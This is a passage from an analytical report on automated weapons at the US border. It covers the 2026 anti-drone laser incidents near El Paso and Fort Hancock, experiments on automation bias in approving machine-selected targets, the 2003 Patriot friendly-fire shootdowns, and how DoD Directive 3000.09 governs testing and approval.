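The towers monitor the ground, and the government turned to a vehicle-mounted 20-kilowatt laser, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, to counter drones. Laser Wars (2026), a newsletter on military lasers, reports that CBP staff borrowed one from the Pentagon and fired it at an unidentified target near Fort Bliss, an army base next to El Paso's airport. They probably fired it on 9 February, the date given in the Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*.

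CBP officials fired at a party balloon they had mistaken for a cartel's drone, according to people briefed on the matter who spoke to The New York Times (2026). One of them said Defense Department officials were present.

Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, ordered the airspace over El Paso closed for ten days, but lifted the order after about eight hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drone flown by a Mexican cartel and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized" (Michigan Public, 2026). The local member of Congress, Veronica Escobar, doubted this. A competing account involving a balloon relies on anonymous officials, but several news organisations heard it from their own sources, while the administration's version has no independent support.

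Reports conflict on whether the laser hit anything. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cites sources who said Homeland Security had shot an object down, but the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot did not hit a target.

The Pentagon allowed CBP to use the laser, according to two people quoted in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026), but the public accounts do not name the person who approved the shot at the balloon.

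The FAA seems to have known about the laser but not to have finished checking whether it was safe. Flying Magazine's *Anti-Drone Laser Test Prompted El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) cites a CBS News report that CBP had notified the FAA, while the Times' sources said that CBP left it too little time to assess the danger to airliners. These accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true. DW reports that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, eleven days after the balloon incident. The Wikipedia article adds that a senior FAA lawyer had repeatedly warned both agencies that the airspace would close unless the uncoordinated tests stopped.

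### A CBP drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, the military fired the same type of laser near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres southeast of El Paso, and shot down a drone. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* and Reuters date the shootdown to Wednesday, 25 February. Funk and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press date it to Thursday, when the FAA restricted more of the airspace and the news came out.

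The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the Defense Department had used its counter-drone powers against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and airliners. Slayton (2026), in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*, notes that the statement did not mention whose drone it was. Members of Congress said it was CBP's, and officials confirmed this to CBS News.

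CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* gives the most direct explanation, which is that CBP had not notified the Pentagon that its aircraft would be in the area. The agencies have not published a fuller account. It remains unclear who gave the order to fire, whether the crew tried to contact CBP first, and whether the drone was sending a signal that could have identified it.

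The drone may have seemed threatening because it was "within military airspace." If the crew assumed that no friendly drone would be there without notice, its presence alone would have looked hostile. Velez-Green made a similar assumption about people in the DMZ, and the Israeli official made one about people near the Gaza fence. At Fort Hancock, the assumption was wrong because one government agency did not know what another was flying.

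Three senior House Democrats blamed the White House for sidestepping a bill that would have trained counter-drone operators and improved coordination between the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA. Senator Tammy Duckworth said she would ask the three departments' inspectors general for a joint investigation (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). The inspectors general do not appear to have published any findings.

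### Whose drone is it?

The laser has a human in the loop, because an operator has to press a button to fire it. It also has more automatic safeguards than most of the weapons described so far. Laser Wars quotes an executive of the manufacturer, AV, who says that after the operator presses the button, the system checks, among other things, that the beam points away from protected zones, the equipment works properly, the laser has locked onto a target, the safety switches are engaged and the software checks are complete. If any check fails, the laser does not fire.

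None of the listed checks covers who owns the target, so a CBP drone in open sky, with the laser locked onto it, would pass them all. The operator could still refuse to fire, but would need a reason, and only CBP knew the drone was its own. Requiring a second or third officer to approve the shot would not have helped unless one of them could find out what CBP was flying.

The simplest remedy is for each agency to send the others its flight plans. But plans change, so the laser's crew also needs live positions. A drone flying at 15 metres per second could be 450 metres from its symbol on the map if its last reported position is 30 seconds old. The crew could mistake a cartel's drone within that distance of the symbol for CBP's, or the reverse. A coded reply from the drone itself would be better, and encryption would keep smugglers from using the signal to avoid patrols.

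A missing reply should not count as proof that a drone is hostile, because the transmitter may be broken or the drone may belong to a farmer. On this border, the crew usually has time to telephone CBP. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, reports more than 1,000 drone incursions a month and describes cartels using drones to drop drugs and watch smuggling routes. At three minutes per call, checking all of them would take about an hour and 40 minutes a day for the whole border. A mass attack with explosive drones would leave no time for calls, but neither February incident was an attack of that kind.

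To avoid shooting down the balloon, CBP needed a clear camera image and the wind speed. Sharing flight data would not have helped, because the balloon had no operator to call. Balloons drift with the wind, so an object that moves steadily against it is not a balloon. An object that moves with the wind might still be a drone, but the crew would have good reason to keep watching before firing.

### What changed after February

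In the joint statement, the agencies promised more cooperation and communication. AVweb's *FAA, Pentagon Clear Border Anti-Drone Lasers* (2026) mentions a temporary halt before the government cleared the laser for use again. In March, the FAA and a Pentagon task force tested it on the fuselage of a grounded Boeing 767 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A spokesperson said that up to eight seconds of fire at maximum effective range caused no structural damage. A beam from closer up would be more intense, and a laser can also harm a pilot's eyes. The testers also concluded that the automatic shutoff reliably prevented unsafe shots.

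On 10 April 2026 the two agencies signed a safety agreement. FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, and that the Pentagon would continue to coordinate its use. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) explains that the agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, so the FAA should need fewer emergency closures.

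This addresses the El Paso dispute better than the Fort Hancock mistake, because the tests examined the danger to airliners, not whether a crew could recognise a friendly drone. Laser Wars notes that the agreement does not seem to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority over the same area.

The military used the laser again on 25 and 26 August, taking down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) reports that officials did not at first say whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico. By 7 September the total had reached 11, and CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that, according to officials, drone activity in the valley had fallen by about 75%. Two weeks is a short period, and the cartels may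 have moved their drones elsewhere along the border or waited.

The same officials said they now coordinate regularly with the FAA to keep the laser from endangering civilians. That should help airliners, but it protects CBP's drones only if CBP reports its flights and the laser's crew sees them before firing.

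## Experiments on people who approve machine-selected targets

Near Fort Hancock, an operator had to press a button before the laser fired, and on the Gaza fence, several soldiers have to agree to a shot. These safeguards work only if they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, an ability that psychologists and political scientists have tested in experiments. The best-documented wartime case is from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

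Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The experiments below measure only the first kind of error. Operators can also trust a machine too little, as with the ignored fence alarms in South Korea.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone warfare. The researchers first showed participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture came back without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot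 agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. It disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults, online |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
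| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, and a border operator sees roughly that, a text label. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to give up an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

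The participants were not soldiers, and the task tested their memory of a picture they could not look at again. Giving way to a robot can also be sensible. Someone who is right 72% of the time should usually defer to a robot that is right 90% of the time, because the robot will be right in almost four out of five disagreements. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was that accurate. In the second experiment they rated it better at the task than themselves, although it had told them that it could be wrong and nobody had told them how often it was right. Their only clue to its accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. A robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed with someone who was right 72% of the time about four times in 12 rounds instead of six, and that difference is hard to notice.

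### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the next experiment, participants could check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their initial answer.

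People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it better than they do.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to take advice. In five practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale. A border force should still take seriously the possibility that a one-hour briefing on AI makes its operators more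 trusting, but Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed and did not test the effect of training.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets adopted about 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. As a share of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

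The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. Training may explain it, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions. But the cadets were also far better at the task, with 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later, when many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

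Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about one time in three. Holbrook's students gave way more than half the time. Training may explain part of the cadets' resistance, but the civilians had none and still resisted more often than Holbrook's students did. This is probably because the cadets and civilians could look at the aircraft and the guide, while Holbrook's students had only a fading memory. This supports giving border operators live video and a second camera.

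People also seem to treat moral advice differently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly, though their written reasons may not match what they would do under pressure. An operator who would reject a machine's advice that a man deserves to die might still accept its label "armed", which under many orders is enough to permit an attack.

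### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the crew had to go on:

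| What the crew had | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them | Any sign that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and that a Tornado descending to land met them |
| No reply when they queried the aircraft's identity electronically | Knowledge that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure |
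| Equipment for the encrypted identity query | The codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used |
| A radio relay through a neighbouring battery | Their own communications equipment, still on its way from the United States, and with it a wider picture of the airspace |

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

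Commanders then wanted a second look before every launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed. The units kept their software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference caused the software to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired by itself. Its missile found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

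The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each group's report made the others "increasingly confident" in the error, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. If Hawley is right instead, nobody meant to fire, and an officer did not know or forgot what the automatic mode would do. That mistake could also happen with a sentry gun that has several modes.

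The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly and that the air defence systems did not share enough information. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this war involved nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

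*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all friendly flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the second rate, but a commander should expect the first when the system recommends firing. Automation also had benefits in this war. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

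Hawley warned the Army about the dangers of relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The problem has continued. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

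### How many machines one person can supervise

The Patriot crews were watching one system, but a border operator may have several robots or drones. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the term "fan-out" for the number that one person can operate at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes the usual formula, which uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up.

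Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a patrol robot can safely run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each before returning to the first. One operator can therefore handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots.

In practice, robots also wait while the operator deals with another robot or works out what is happening. If each robot waits 15 seconds, it takes up 30 seconds instead of 15, and the result falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

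Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found in a drone simulation that including waiting times cut predicted operator capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when operators only had to step in for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. These cuts would reduce the five robots above to one or two in the worst case and about three in the better one.

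The formula still assumes an orderly rotation from one robot to the next. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it does not account for false alarms. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) concludes that the older models are too optimistic, partly because their neglect time conflates the robot's capabilities with the human's behavior.

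For border surveillance, the most serious omission is the variation in how long the operator's visits to each robot last. Suppose one of the five robots finds a man holding something long, and the operator spends three minutes on him instead of 15 seconds. The other four robots each go unattended for 225 seconds, nearly four times the safe limit. If one of them is armed and has also found somebody, that person's life may depend on how soon the operator gets to that robot.

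The formula can also produce very large numbers. In the NATO example, where each drone flies for ten hours and needs one two-minute check, it gives 301 drones per operator if the targets come at an even pace. The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the operator's decisions, so an operator who approves every recommendation after two seconds has a very high fan-out.

Operators can also have too little to do. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably stay vigilant for so long when nothing happens. Reducing the number of machines each operator watches would therefore not solve everything, because an operator with one quiet tower may still miss the only event of the month.

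### Which remedies work

The evidence for training is the strongest, though still thin. The cadets' results fit the idea that training helps. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. The kind of training also seems to matter. An investigating board had criticised the earlier training for "rote drills", and according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Patriot (2004), simulators did not prepare crews for false targets. A course on spotting the software's mistakes would probably help more than a lecture on how neural networks work. An army could check this by randomly assigning soldiers to one or the other and testing them a month later.

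Showing the machine's confidence changes what people do, but not always for the better. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. That was sensible given what they had been told, but both advisers were wrong equally often, so the extra trust was unwarranted. A confidence score on a border display could mislead operators in the same way if the manufacturer measured it on clear days and the operator reads it in fog. About nine in ten alerts marked 90% should be right at that post and in that weather. If the force has not checked this, it would do better to show the picture without the score.

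A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft was about to change course. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first does not seem to be enough when people have nothing to check afterwards. The delay has to provide new information, such as another camera angle, and the Israeli army's two-minute approval hardly leaves time for that.

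Recording the operator's first judgement would still be useful because it would show when the operator and the software disagree. The system could then keep the weapon locked until someone has checked the target again.

A second approver can make matters worse if one person's verdict sways the other, as in Central Command's account of the F/A-18. The second person should therefore see the raw video without the software's label or the first person's verdict. Both should have to agree before the weapon can fire, and the second should be free to say "I can't tell". None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, but researchers could easily do so by repeating the aircraft task with pairs and letting half of the second approvers see what the first had decided.

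**Planted test targets** are wrong recommendations that a supervisor mixes in with real ones, such as a recording of a farmer with a spade, labeled "armed". The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train with "unbriefed surprises", as Hawley's 2007 report quotes it, and planted targets would extend this to ordinary shifts. They could also counter automation bias, which can grow as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who know that last week's recommendations included three deliberate errors have a reason to keep checking new ones.

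It takes many tests to measure how reliably one operator catches wrong recommendations. An operator who approves 8% of them has a 19% chance of catching all 20 wrong recommendations planted as tests (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19). At one test a week, those 20 tests would take about five months. A force would have to pool results across whole units to see whether its procedure works.

Planted targets can also be dangerous, because an operator who suspects a drill may press the button more readily when the target is a real person. Supervisors should therefore run the tests at the identification step, with the weapon locked. They should also include recordings of genuine attackers so that operators cannot pass by rejecting everything.

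### Would people do better without the machine?

People who defend targeting software reply that unaided humans also make terrible mistakes. On 23 March 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed several factors, including poor communications, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data from their combat system and overrode it. Even in Holbrook's experiments, people were wrong about 30% of the time before the robot gave any advice.

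The reply is a good one, and the experiments cannot refute it. They used advisers that were right only half the time, so trusting them could do harm but could hardly do any good on average. A real system would usually be right more often than that. Suppose that 1,000 unarmed people approach a fence, and that an operator working alone would mistake 50 of them for gunmen. If the software mistakes only 20, and the operator trusts it too much and approves 60% of those errors, then 12 unarmed people are in danger instead of 50, despite strong automation bias.

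The advantage disappears if the software lets the force watch far more people. At the same error rates, a system watching 5,000 people instead of 1,000 would put 60 in danger. A fair comparison has to count how many people are harmed in total as well as the error rate.

To test this for a particular border, researchers could record several thousand approaches in which they know who was armed. They would then randomly assign trained operators to judge the recordings alone, with the software, or with the software and one of the remedies, and would also run the software by itself. The recordings should include night, fog and farm tools, and almost everyone in them should be harmless, as at a real fence. The sessions should last as long as a real shift. The researchers would count unarmed people wrongly approved as targets separately from attackers missed, because a single accuracy score could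 improve even if operators approved more unarmed people, as long as they missed fewer attackers.

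## Testing and approval: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An experiment of that kind would measure the error rates of a force's software and operators, but someone would still have to decide whether those rates were good enough. The most detailed public procedure for this decision is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in its own weapons.

### Which version is in force

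The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the first version required a senior review of some weapons without explaining how to get one, and that the revision explained how. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments in the previous section and was then the responsible Pentagon official, called the changes relatively minor.

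President Donald Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. His memorandum also requires a review every year, which according to CSIS is the directive's first fixed review cycle. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. A 27 September article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the new text was still not public, and none seems to have appeared since.

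Outsiders have to rely on the 2023 version of the directive. The Pentagon may already have replaced it without saying so, since it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly, as NDTV reported. According to that doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Congress may write parts of the procedure into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would codify the senior review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of autonomous systems, and the committee rejected the strictest limits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. In late November, Defense Daily's *HASC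 Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that Congress was still negotiating the final text, so none of this is law yet.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it is also unclear who will decide what is appropriate.

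The directive's standard for human judgement does not require a person to look at each target. A former member of the office that rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that the critical human role is to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. On that reading, a commander who switches on an automatic gun at dusk has exercised his judgement for the whole night. That may be adequate against rockets, because he knows what is coming and few harmless things fly like a rocket. At a border fence, he would be authorising force against people before they arrived, without knowing who they would be.

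The directive limits how broad an order can be before the weapon counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class of targets. An operator can select "those four men by the drain" as a group, but "anyone who passes the third post tonight" is a class. A gun that acts on the second order selects its own targets and is therefore autonomous, whatever the rank of the person who gave the order.

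The Senate bill would make human judgement more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. If a man were shot at a border, those records could show whether the software had detected a rifle or only inferred one from where he was walking.

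### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

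Before development, the officials review the design and plans to check whether the weapon would keep to the time and area that its commander intends, how it accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and how the developers propose to test it. Before fielding, they need to see test results under realistic conditions, trained operators, controls that those operators understand, and a system for monitoring the weapon in service. They can still refuse approval then, but refusal is harder because the Pentagon will already have spent the development money.

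Four kinds of weapon can skip both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are supposed to act autonomously
- weapons that attack equipment by themselves, under an operator's supervision, to defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

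The Pentagon has to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, but the directive doesn't require it to publish the reasons. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review.

### Three guns at one post

Imagine that the US Army protects a staffed border post with three guns.

| Gun | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator-fired gun:** software finds people, and an operator selects each target and fires | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if the gun has no automatic mode |
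| **Automatic gun against people:** selects people and fires by itself | Autonomous | Needed before development and before fielding, even if an operator can stop it |
| **Automatic gun against drones:** selects drones and fires by itself to defend the post | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Not needed while it meets every condition of the exemption |

The operator-fired gun could lose its exemption if the manufacturer has built in an automatic mode, as in the Super aEgis II. The main text of the directive calls for senior review of such a gun. The directive's flow chart is looser, because its test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. An official could read this as exempting the gun if the Army promises to leave the automatic mode off. The stricter reading is safer, because the Army could break that promise more easily than it could install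 a missing automatic mode.

The gun that shoots drones must meet more conditions. Someone must supervise it and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The post must have people in it, although since 2023 the gun can stand elsewhere. The attack must also be sudden or massed, which hardly describes a single slow drone that an operator can watch for five minutes. If the turret can also tilt down and select people as targets, it needs the same review as the automatic gun used against people.

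A mistake can kill people even when the exemption applies. The exemption covers attacks on "materiel", the military word for equipment, and does not expressly exclude aircraft with people inside, such as the two that Patriot crews shot down in 2003.

The directive binds only the Pentagon. If CBP, the US border agency, owned the guns, the directive would not require any of these approvals, even for the automatic gun meant for use against people. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in border control or law enforcement. The directive covers sales and transfers to other countries, but it has no clause on lending a weapon to another US agency, as the Pentagon did with the laser near El Paso.

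### When the link fails

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive explicitly restricted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed robots. If communications failed or became unreliable, the weapon could not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. It could still finish an attack that the operator had ordered.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no such sentence. Its nearest requirement is that a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing. A weapon without a communications link can't get that input, so it must break off. This restrains a robot that has left its permitted area or exceeded its time limit, but not necessarily a gun that is still within both.

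The definitions partly replace the missing rule. A gun that fires only on its operator's command while the link works, but picks its own targets when the link fails, has an autonomous mode and needs senior review if it can fire at people. A designer could already have classified such a gun as autonomous and asked for approval in 2012, so the change since then is smaller than it looks. Similarly, the gun that shoots drones no longer fits the exemption for supervised weapons once nobody can stop it, so it should stop firing or switch to a second link.

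Still, the old sentence was clearer, and engineers could test it directly by cutting the link repeatedly and checking whether the weapon ever chose a target. The Pentagon has a reason not to restore it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US forces must prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which may make remotely controlled weapons useless. That argument is much weaker for a border post, which can have a buried cable, a radio and a patrol nearby.

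### What 3,000 clean trials show

The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, along with checks for hacking and unexpected behaviour. It sets no public threshold for passing. Weapons must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the Pentagon says this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

We can work out what a pass mark would demand. The Army tests the automatic gun against people with unarmed volunteers and a camera in place of the barrel. In each trial one volunteer walks towards the fence, and the gun fails if it selects him as a target. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials:

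0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 3,000 such trials put the rate below 1 in 1,000, and 30 put it only below 1 in 10. Israel Aerospace Industries has not disclosed how many trials its border system completed.

A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 trials for the same claim. The tester also has to decide the number of trials beforehand. A team that keeps testing until the record looks good, or dismisses failures as faults in the test set-up, can make almost any weapon pass.

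Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is a poor standard for this gun. If ten unarmed people come within range each day, a gun at that limit would wrongly select three or four of them a year. To show that it would make less than one such mistake in ten years, the Army would have to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 36,500, which would take about 110,000 trials without an error. At 20 trials a day, that would take fifteen years, compared with five months for the 3,000 trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Live trials alone can hardly establish that such a gun is safe at a busy fence.

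Testers must first decide what counts as a failure. The directive defines an unintended engagement by what the commander or operator meant to attack. If a commander has ordered the gun to fire at everyone in a zone, testers could record the killing of a farmer as a success. The test plan should therefore list the people the gun must never select, including farmers, children, the army's own soldiers and anyone trying to surrender.

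### Why the real failure rate may be higher

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of service. Neither is easy to arrange.

For example, if all 3,000 trials took place on clear days, they don't measure how the gun performs in fog. If fog covers the border 5% of the time and the gun fails in one of every 20 foggy approaches, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 400, despite the perfect test record. Spreading the trials over a whole year is better, but only about 150 would fall in fog, and 150 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate in fog is below 2%.

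Trials on the same day, in the same field and with the same volunteers also tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per day and *ρ* measures how similar results from the same day are. If the Army runs 300 trials a day for ten days and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is about 31. The 3,000 trials then count as about 97 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

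A system that tests well can also do worse on different terrain. South Korea's AI mine detector did much worse in natural ground than on a standard test site. A gun whose sensors have only recorded people crossing an open range may do badly when crops hide their legs or a wall hides them below the chest.

Decoys are harder to test for, because an enemy looks for the situation that the testers missed instead of choosing one at random. Once he has found a trick that works nine times in ten, an average over ordinary approaches is of little use to the defender. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related danger in his letter to the Pentagon about the revision, warning that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents so that host countries would restrict American bases or flights. The Army should have a separate team try to fool the gun and report what worked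 and how long it took, which a failure rate does not show.

When the manufacturer updates the software, the new version is, strictly speaking, a different weapon with no test record. A manufacturer that issues an update every month will never complete a five-month trial of any version. The directive requires new tests after changes, using automated tools where feasible, to check that critical safety features still work. Engineers could run the new version on recordings of all 3,000 approaches overnight. But the old software controlled where the camera pointed, so the recordings can't show what the camera would have captured if the new version had pointed it elsewhere.

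A better design keeps the part that blocks firing small and separate, so that updates to the recognition software don't change it and its test results stay valid. Engineers will want to change the rest often, and the directive encourages this by requiring a weapon's makers to show, before it is fielded, that they can reprogram it quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but quick corrections will also have had the least testing.

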